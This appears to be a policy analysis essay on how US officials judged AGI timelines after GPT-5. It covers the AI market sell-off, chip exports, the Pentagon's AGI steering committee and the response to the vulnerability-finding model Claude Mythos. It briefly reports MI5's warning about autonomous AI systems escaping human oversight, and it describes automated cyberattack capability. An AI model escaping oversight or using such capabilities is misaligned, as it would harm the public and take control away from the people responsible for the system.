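| AGI is near | Several companies build it within months of one another and compete away the profits | A few companies build it, hold on to their lead and charge accordingly |
| AGI is far | Progress levels off, and data center owners can't repay their loans | AI becomes a very profitable kind of ordinary software |

Storm expected the bottom-left combination. People who infer from a bubble that AGI is distant overlook the combination above it, in which investors lose money on a technology that works. The investor Ray Dalio described the mistake to the Financial Times in 2025. He said that a major new technology would certainly change the world and be successful, but that some people were "confusing that with the investments being successful" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*).

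One way this could happen is if the benefits go to customers. Sacks observed in August 2025 that the leading models were about equally good. If that remained true up to AGI, each company could win business by undercutting the others, and an employer might pay a few hundred dollars for work that used to cost $100,000. The economy would gain enormously, but the developers might not recover what they had spent. An improvement in AI had already hurt investors in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 raised the prospect of good AI that needed less computing power, and shares in chipmakers and electricity companies fell.

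Loans can also fall due before the technology makes enough money to repay them. Storm describes a $300 billion deal under which Oracle was to supply OpenAI with computing power. Oracle had to build the data centers before it could collect any revenue, and OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year, did not have $300 billion. A lender who needs repayment in 2028 can go bankrupt over a technology that becomes profitable in 2030. A forecast that is off by two years can ruin a company with debts, but the error is small for someone planning national defense.

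Slow adoption can have the same effect while the technology improves quickly. The most common obstacle in the MIT study was that people did not want to adopt new tools, and better models do not automatically fix that. If Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's diffusion argument is right, investors will be disappointed whether or not AGI is close. AGI skeptics who make that argument should therefore be wary of citing a bubble as separate evidence that the technology has stalled.

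Bank of England staff note that 2025 prices could instead prove too low if AI turns out to be as transformative as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects.

### How a crash could delay AGI

A crash could delay AGI even if the bubble itself was not evidence about when AGI would arrive. Frontier developers depend on outside funding, which a panic could cut off. The Bank of England staff cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that companies would spend $2.9 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2028. About $1.5 trillion of that would have to come from outside investors and lenders, including $800 billion from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. The large technology companies could pay for the rest out of their own earnings. If outside funding stopped completely, roughly half of the planned construction would be at risk.

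The length of the delay this would cause depends on what happened next. If a developer suddenly had half as much computing power as it expected, but its training runs then resumed growing fivefold a year, it would be only about five months behind. A lasting slowdown would cause a much longer delay. If computing power only doubled each year, a 25-fold increase that used to take two years would take more than four and a half. These figures overstate the delay to AI progress, because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods and buyers could still use the chips of bankrupt companies.

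An official can allow for a possible crash without judging whether AI is overpriced today. If there is a 30% chance of a crash that would delay AGI by two years, the expected date of AGI moves back by about seven months.

A crash could harm national security for reasons unrelated to AGI. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), the consultant Said Kaymakci imagined that a defense agency had built its systems on OpenAI's products and the company then collapsed when its funding ran out. Lindsay's fear that a crash would coincide with a crisis over Taiwan doesn't depend on AGI either. A government should take both dangers seriously regardless of when or whether it expects AGI.

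### The sell-off of autumn 2026

A little over a year later, on November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its October 6 record. The Nasdaq 100 alone lost $2.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 17%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI and had borrowed heavily, had lost at least half their value in a month. In December, 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip stocks had fallen by a quarter over October and November.

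Models kept improving as prices fell that autumn, so the falling prices were not a good sign that AI progress was stalling. The record score on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test that GPT-5 had done badly on, came out a month after the worst day of the sell-off.

Investors gave other reasons for selling. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and voters had rejected data centers in local ballots two days before the crash. In *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, Oreskovic (2026) connects those rejections with the losses at companies that equip data centers. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity due to open in 2028. Interest rates had risen over the summer, making it harder for smaller companies to borrow. Investors also doubted that the enormous sums going into AI would earn a good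 return. Ted Parkhill, a fund manager, said the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI", and in the same interview he said there was "no question" that AI would transform the world.

Some of the losses came from AI doing well. In the last week of October, Alphabet had its worst day on record, falling 13%, after growth in Google's search advertising slowed. Lang and Uberti (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, attribute the slowdown partly to people using Google's own AI to get answers. Intel fell 29% after forecasting weak sales of personal computers, which had suffered because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. Earlier in the month, Anthropic had published figures showing soaring revenue. In September, the Nasdaq had slipped by well under 1% after AI executives called for the industry to slow down,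 as CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports. A worry that AI is advancing too fast gives little reason to conclude that AGI is far away.

The market strategists and fund managers quoted in The Straits Times talk about permits, power grids and borrowing costs, and none mentions AGI. An official who took the 1.4% fall of August 2025 as a sign that AGI was distant should, to be consistent, have drawn a much stronger conclusion from a one-day fall four times as large. But an election result and higher interest rates were about as likely whether or not AGI was near, so by Bayes' rule they should hardly change anyone's estimate. The threat to data center construction is different because it could delay AGI by leaving developers short of computing power, but an official could have learned about it from the election results without looking at share prices.

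Share prices would be more informative if investors knew something about AI that outsiders did not, for example if people close to a developer were selling because its latest training run had failed. Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to such knowledge because it also reflects interest rates, export rules and electricity supply. Anthropic was planning to list its shares that autumn, though some analysts wondered whether the sell-off would affect the timing. Once it listed, outsiders would have a daily price for a company whose business is frontier models, but even that price would reflect guesses about both the technology and who would profit from it.

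## What laws, chip exports and defense plans show about influence

Official acts are better evidence of what GPT-5 changed than the remarks of Sacks and Krishnan. A law or an export policy has a date and usually takes months to negotiate, while a post on X takes a few minutes to write. Nothing the government did before GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, can have resulted from the launch. A later act might have, but only if the government was not already moving toward it.

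| Date | Official act | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Deal to supply the United Arab Emirates with advanced AI chips | Keep the Gulf on American technology instead of Chinese |
| Mid-July 2025 | Nvidia may again sell its H20 chip to China | Keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Global dominance through exports and adoption |
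| July 31, 2025 | Senate bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI | Prepare the armed forces for AGI |
| **August 7, 2025** | **OpenAI releases GPT-5** | |
| August 11, 2025 | Trump confirms a 15% government share of H20 revenue | Payment for allowing the sales |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to China for a 25% share | American jobs, manufacturing and revenue |
| December 18, 2025 | The Pentagon committee becomes law | Prepare for AI beyond any existing system |
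| January 9, 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | Military AI dominance |

### Chip exports before and after the launch

The Emirates deal came during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. In the same week, his administration scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world. Sacks argued that such limits would push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. His argument already reflected the market-share view of the AI race, three months before GPT-5 was released. "We didn't strike the UAE deal because GPT-5 disappointed," Mowshowitz writes, pointing out that the deal came first.

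The decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China came before GPT-5's release. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weakened chip that would comply with American export limits. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers hooked on American technology, and that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also linked the sales to a trade deal over rare earth magnets. Trump confirmed the government's share of the revenue four days after GPT-5's release, which could make the two look connected, but he was setting the price of sales his administration had agreed to weeks earlier.

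Views about AGI could affect whether someone accepts Mowshowitz's objection to the chip sales. He argues that American chips are the best way to train or run a Chinese model, and he blames DeepSeek's failure to release a successor to R1 on Beijing's pressure to use Huawei chips. He thinks it matters who owns and uses the computing power, while the administration was focused on who manufactured it. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has a strong reason to agree with him, because whoever owns the chips could use them to build it. The sales may look better to someone who expects decades of ordinary competition. A loss of belief in near-term AGI could therefore have loosened chip policy, if it had come before the policy changed.

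GPT-5 could plausibly have influenced only one of these chip decisions, the one on the H200. That decision was a real change of policy between July and December. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and Lutnick's assurance that China would get only the fourth-best chip no longer held, though Trump still excluded Nvidia's newest chips. Less fear of a Chinese AGI may explain the change, but other explanations are at least as good. Trump's announcement was about jobs and money. Washington and Beijing had reached a trade truce in the autumn, and Nvidia had lobbied hard. Beijing had also been discouraging its companies from buying the H20, so a weakened chip no longer had much appeal.

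Congress moved in the opposite direction that month. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the annual defense act banned DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon and restricted American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. Kraus calls the chip sales a notable exception to the trend. If GPT-5 had calmed all of Washington about Chinese AI, Congress would probably have relaxed too.

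Mowshowitz is therefore right that the administration had chosen its course before GPT-5. His claim that the launch "changes nothing" is harder to establish from dates, because an event can sustain a policy it didn't start. For example, an adviser who opposed the H200 sales because they thought AGI was near may have found colleagues less willing to listen in December than in July. Showing that this happened would take an account from someone involved in the argument.

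### The AGI committee that became law

The best evidence against the idea that skeptics had won Washington over is a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on July 31, 2025, a week before GPT-5 came out. The bill would create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon and give it five duties, all concerning AGI. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) defines AGI as a system that could match or outdo people at most kinds of mental work. AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), an entry in a science policy tracker, lists one cosponsor, a Democrat.

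Most bills with one cosponsor never advance, but this one was included in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress passes every year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version on September 10 and the Senate passed its own on October 9. Leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated a joint text, which they released on December 8, and Trump signed it ten days later. Congress therefore had four months after GPT-5's launch to drop the bill's proposed committee.

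The negotiators kept it and renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), makes the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs the committee's co-chairs. They are the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries in charge of acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget; and the chief digital and AI officer, who runs the Pentagon's main AI office.

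The committee's first duty is to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The policy must cover how the Pentagon would test, adopt and govern these systems and limit their risks. The committee must also forecast how current models, AI agents, new chip designs and other technologies could lead to AGI over several time spans, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it.

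The committee must also assess how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders, and write a strategy for adopting and overseeing it. The strategy must include ways for people to override the AI and rough estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure required. Finally, the committee must study how adversaries might use advanced AI, including AGI, and develop defenses.

The law set an April 1, 2026, deadline for creating the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

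Comparing Rounds's bill with the law gives a rough measure of how far AGI had fallen out of favor. AGI appears in all five of the committee's duties in the bill and in four of the six in the law. The other two refer to "advanced or general purpose" AI. The law omits the bill's definition of AGI, as Kraus notes, and also Rounds's suggestion that the Pentagon look into loan guarantees and purchase commitments to pay for AGI. It adds the duty to plan for systems beyond any that exist, the work on human override, and the quarterly meetings.

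The text does not explain the new name. GPT-5 could have influenced it, since "AGI" had become a slightly embarrassing word by autumn, even in Silicon Valley, and a negotiator might have wanted a more sober one. But a broader name also suits a committee with broader duties, and it lets the members do useful work even if AGI is far away. Official labels are a poor guide to forecasts in any case. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in November 2026, although some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

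Descriptions of the provision differed in whether they mentioned AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used the term in its headline, even though the committee's name no longer included it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, has one sentence on section 1535, which refers to "advanced AI strategy" and doesn't mention AGI. Someone who read only the briefing could easily conclude that Congress had lost interest in AGI.

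The strongest part of this evidence is that somebody rewrote the provision line by line after GPT-5 came out and left AGI in most of the duties. That makes it unlikely that the provision survived in a 1,259-page law only because nobody noticed it. If Washington had decided that AGI was no longer a worry, it could easily have deleted a few paragraphs.

The final votes, 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, reveal very little about members' views on AGI because they were votes on the whole defense act. Members could also support the committee without believing in near-term AGI, since it is the kind of inexpensive planning that Horowitz and Lauren Kahn were willing to accept. Section 1535 still shows that Congress thought AGI worth the attention of senior officers. It gives no date for AGI and calls for analysis over "multiple time horizons".

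The deadlines suggest that few people in Congress were planning for the earliest forecasts. If Jack Clark's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 was right, the Pentagon's report on how to prepare would arrive at about the same time as the technology. But Rounds had put both deadlines in his bill before GPT-5 came out, so the launch can't have caused the slow timetable.

### Whether the committee was formed

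Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material up to June 30, 2026 showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee by April 1 or held a first meeting. This does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce either step.

To hurry the committee along, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on March 3 to ask for a staff briefing on it within 60 days. In the letter, published by his office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks proposes that the committee study whether AI could become so good at AI research that its abilities grow very quickly, and whether this could give one country an "enduring AI lead". He also wanted to know how the United States would detect a secret Chinese project.

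This is the rapid takeoff theory that Sacks had declared wrong seven months earlier, now in a formal request from a senator in the president's party. Banks did not say he believed it. "We do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly," he wrote, and he thought the Pentagon should prepare for a variety of possibilities. His position is close to the one Krishnan's critics had recommended, and it was evidently still respectable among Republicans after GPT-5.

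Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, is by law a member of the committee. On May 14, six weeks after the deadline for forming it, he testified to a House subcommittee. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes the Pentagon's AI work at length but mentions neither the committee nor AGI. He may have had more urgent things to discuss, since American forces were using his office's systems in a war. Still, the committee was probably not a priority for him.

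Basumallik and colleagues explain how the committee, even if it exists, could accomplish nothing. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its members are busy and may send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies the law but postpones the hard disagreements. Depending on when it started, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. They also see ways it could succeed. The Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous weapons, and steady interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep this one active.

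Proposals for more work on AGI continued anyway. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of requests for the next defense act, includes an annual assessment of China's progress toward AGI and a new duty for the chief digital and AI officer to address threats from AGI. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026, goes much further. It proposes an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" with war games, its own definitions of different levels of AGI, and a study of whether the Pentagon should run a secure, centralized project to build AGI itself. Members can file amendments without anyone else's support, so this one is evidence only of Harrigan's own position.

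### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo dated January 9. The memo opens by citing an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" global AI dominance. Trump signed that order in January 2025, so the strategy's stated starting point predates GPT-5 by more than six months.

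Hegseth plans to turn the armed forces into an "AI-first" fighting force as quickly as possible. Kraus quotes his memo's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and describes a "Barrier Removal Board" that would clear away whatever slowed the work. The memo also says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system will not do what its users intend.

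This is partly the program that Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had asked for. By May 2026, according to Stanley, 1.2 million people were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, and it had deployed 60,000 AI agents. But Horowitz and Kahn had described the contest with China as a marathon, whereas Hegseth wrote his memo for a short race.

The computing plans Stanley described are just as mixed. They include both the huge training centers that Webster expected from sprinters and the smaller sites near users that he expected from marathoners. The Pentagon's largest sites would have at least 100 megawatts of computing capacity each and would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Regional centers of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models for particular commands, and units of up to one megawatt would go to the front, some on trucks or ships.

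The strategy is not enough to show that AGI skepticism shaped it, let alone that GPT-5 did. An official who thought AGI was two years away could have written it, and so could one who thought AGI was a fantasy, since both would want the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. The sentence about imperfect alignment is some evidence of Hegseth's priorities, because a person who feared losing control of a very capable AI would be unlikely to accept it. But plenty of people expect AGI soon and do not fear it.

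### The US-China commission and a British comparison

In its November 2025 annual report, one official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, did not repeat its earlier call for an AGI Manhattan Project. Its big technology goal this time was for the United States to be "Quantum First" in quantum computing by 2030.

Skeptics can fairly cite the timing as evidence of a change of mood, but the evidence is weak. The commission draws up a new list every year, and Congress already had its advice on AGI and had not acted on it. Leaving a proposal off the list does not withdraw it. The commissioners had never published a forecast for AGI, and they gave no sign that GPT-5 had changed their expectations.

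Interest in AGI also persisted on Capitol Hill in the weeks after GPT-5's launch. On September 18, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a forum in the Capitol on what AGI could mean for national security, according to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Because the institute campaigns on AI risk, the forum is better evidence that advocates still had access than that officials agreed with them.

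Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, became more outspoken about AI after GPT-5. In his annual speech on October 16, 2025, he warned of autonomous AI systems that might escape human oversight. He said he was not predicting the plot of a Hollywood film, but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. MI5 was thinking about the problem with other parts of the government, including the AI Security Institute.

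McCallum gave no date for AI systems that might escape oversight. His point did not depend on AGI, since an AI could escape oversight without matching people at most tasks. His speech shows that an allied intelligence chief was still willing to raise the subject ten weeks after GPT-5's disappointing release. Britain had also spent two years building an institute to study these risks, so its officials had more information to draw on than reviews of GPT-5.

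### Counting AGI believers in Congress

Votes and letters show the views of only a few members. A survey posted online in January 2026 was meant to cover all of them. Its creator used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with web search to collect every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried that AI could threaten humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

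About 20 members of Congress, or roughly 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously. There was no obvious partisan divide among them, though most of those who worried about human survival were Democrats. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of the total. Members of both parties talked a great deal about China.

The creator warned that the scores were noisy, and the list shows why. Representative Eric Burlison is included because he said AI would be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which most AGI skeptics would accept. The quote for Rounds is about terrorists designing viruses. The list omits Ritchie Torres, despite his remarks about superintelligence at the June 2025 hearing, and Banks, who wrote his letter about self-improving AI less than two months after the survey. The true number could be well above or below 20.

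Silence is also hard to interpret. A legislator who never mentions AI may doubt that AGI is coming, or may focus on other issues, such as agriculture.

The survey can't show whether GPT-5 changed anyone's mind, even if every score is correct, because it has no earlier count for comparison. It also mixes statements from different years. The quotes for Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda resemble what they said at the June 2025 hearing, and the evidence for Dan Crenshaw is a 2023 podcast. If all three had quietly stopped believing in AGI in August, they would still be on the list. A better test would score the same members on what they said in the six months before the launch and again on the six months after it, and people would check a sample of the scores. A fall from 40 believers to 20 would then support the skeptics' story, while a rise from 10 to 20 would contradict it.

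## How officials responded to Claude Mythos and other strong models in 2026

On April 7, 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. President Trump signed an executive order in response eight weeks later. The episode is useful to compare with August 2025 because largely the same officials were reacting to a model that had alarmed people instead of disappointing them as GPT-5 had.

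### How fast models improved after GPT-5

Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps with little help, improved quickly in the months after GPT-5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about six and a half hours, compared with about three and a half for GPT-5 on METR's revised set of tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The best horizon had more than tripled in six months, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

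*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the updated figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers use a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. In 2025, Epoch AI gave much the same reason for expecting post-training gains to become more expensive.

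Mythos was too capable for METR's test. When METR added an early version to its results on May 8, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures instead estimated Mythos's time horizon from its score on Epoch AI's index, and got 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. That would be nearly three doublings in the two months since Opus 4.6. The estimate is shaky because it extends the relationship between the two measures well beyond the range in which anyone had checked it.

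In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautions that Mythos is a single data point and may reflect an unusually large training run. If so, it was a better test of scaling than GPT-5 was, and the result pointed to the opposite of what Gary Marcus had concluded from GPT-5.

Mathematics provided evidence of AI progress independent of METR's tasks. In the spring, an amateur used a single prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The solution used a new method that experts think could have wider uses.

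In a November assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In April, Anthropic had credited the Mythos jump to human researchers, according to Forecasting AI Futures. Sacks had argued in 2025 that a rapid takeoff was not happening. METR's estimate is the first good evidence that one ingredient of such a takeoff, AI speeding up AI research, was in place. But it was published five months after Trump signed his order, so it cannot have influenced the officials who wrote the order.

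### What Mythos could do

Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Human reviewers had missed some of them for years. The model could also write working attacks, combine several flaws into one attack, and help people with little expertise find flaws. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

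Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from the public and offered it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the program's members.

Some experts wondered whether the warnings were a marketing ploy, and few outsiders could check. Britain's AI Security Institute did test Mythos. It called the model a "step up" from earlier models that were already improving rapidly, and found that it could exploit systems with weak security. This finding is narrower than Anthropic's, but it came from a government body with no commercial interest in the model.

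Other companies' models were close behind Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well in British government tests of whether a model could carry out a complete cyberattack. It also quotes Dario Amodei's guess that other American developers were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese developers perhaps six to 12 months behind. Jack Clark said that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar ones within months. Sacks's observation that the leading companies stay close together therefore still held in the spring of 2026, but close competition had not prevented a sudden jump in capability that made the leading models far more dangerous.

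### The White House changes its tone

Before Mythos, the administration publicly treated fear of AI as a bigger problem than AI itself. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". On March 20, 2026, less than three weeks before the launch, the White House published a legislative framework that aimed to give American companies largely free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*.

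Vance grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes a conference call in which he told Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft, "We all need to work together on this." TheWrap places the call in the same week as reports that unauthorized users had reached the model, which would make it late April. But heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* places a call by Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a week before the launch. At least one call probably did happen that early, because heise online published its report in early April, the week of the launch. If so, Vance was responding to what he had learned in private, before Mythos made headlines.

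On the day of the launch, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to make sure the banks were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

Ten days later, on April 17, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei, although the administration was still fighting his company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. In response, Trump had told every federal agency to stop using them, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". A judge had blocked Trump's directive in March. After the meeting, the White House sounded much friendlier.

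Officials wanted to use Mythos as well as guard against it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by early May the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The NSA's quick start supports the view that a government cyber unit can adopt a new model within weeks, even when most organizations take years. Delays elsewhere had more to do with politics and access than with the technology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, still had no access in late April, and the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's own label. Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic",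 according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. It worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government too. Anthropic said computing power was not a problem. No law gave the White House the power to refuse, and the administration had spent a year attacking AI regulation, but it was now deciding case by case who could use a particular model. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had rejected the slowdown story in 2025, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

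### From a formal review to a voluntary one

In early May, officials were discussing much stronger measures than the order Trump eventually signed. The New York Times reported that one option was a formal government review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. On May 5, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models early. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* calls the shift "a sea change".

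On May 13, the House Homeland Security Committee received a briefing on Mythos, and 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), requests a plan to handle the many newly discovered flaws, early access for trusted defenders, a way to detect sudden jumps in what models can do, and help for hospitals, utilities and others in installing patches. The members asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written plan within 45.

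By the time the White House had a draft order ready to sign, on May 21, the idea of compulsory review had gone. Most of the draft told the government to strengthen its own computer systems and created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The part about new models worked in three steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies would develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. A model above it would be a "covered frontier model".
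2. A developer could ask whether a model it was building met the threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government could together choose those partners, who would use the model early to find and fix flaws.

Every step was voluntary for the developer. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full draft, which also says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

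Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already in the air. Sacks, who had left his job as AI czar but still advised the president, had phoned Trump that morning without telling White House staff, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also spoke with Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), though Musk denied killing the order. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

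Other companies were less hostile. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the order, and The Decoder reports that some companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Their complaint was reasonable, because if Amodei was right that his American rivals were one to three months behind, a 90-day wait could use up a developer's whole lead unless its rivals waited too.

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* says that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models would only get more powerful. Senior aides met on June 1, with Sacks joining by phone, and Trump gave his approval that night. He signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

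The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft. The two texts are otherwise almost identical, and the clause against licensing is the same word for word.

The final round of changes was smaller than some press accounts suggested. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says that the canceled version had "stricter requirements", and cites a source who credited Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary while others wanted to make it mandatory. The same source said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing. They may well have, but the draft that Trump refused to sign already included that clause and already made the framework voluntary. Sacks's phone call therefore led to a shorter waiting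 period and a 12-day delay. The bigger retreat, from possible government approval to voluntary cooperation, happened between early May and May 21, while officials were still supposed to be planning a signing ceremony.

### Sacks on the cyber threat

Sacks helped weaken the order, but in April he had warned about Mythos on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, telling listeners to "take this seriously". He accused Anthropic of a habit of scaring people and said one always had to ask whether a warning was "part of their Chicken Little routine". But with cyber, he said, "this is more on the real side". He later disputed reports that he had played the threat down, and his April remarks support him.

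He explained that models that write better code will also be better at finding bugs, and that a model that finds enough bugs can combine them into an attack. This fits his August 2025 essay, which praised the progress of the latest models. He could take Mythos seriously without retracting anything he had said about a rapid takeoff.

Sacks's conduct in May is harder to follow. He attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing, according to Fortune (2026). He then told Trump that voluntary testing could become licensing in practice, that it would slow American companies down, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. When Trump signed the 30-day version, Sacks praised it for expressly forbidding a new licensing system, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on NewsBusters, a partisan conservative site.

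A person could raise any of these objections without doubting what AI can do. Sacks was claiming that governments tend to turn voluntary programs into compulsory ones. Trump explained that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 could have said the same with more urgency. The fight over the order is therefore poor evidence that AGI skeptics still ran AI policy, although the president clearly listened to people who disliked "doomers".

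Semafor reports that the order's critics found allies among officials at the council Hassett directs, even though he had suggested something like drug approval. They also found allies on the staff of Vance, who had been among the first to worry.

### How much Mythos changed

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, who study technology policy at the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argue that concern about Mythos did "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". In CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, they point out that sharing models under the order is voluntary and that the largest developers had already agreed to let CAISI test theirs. The order mainly extends existing practice to more agencies.

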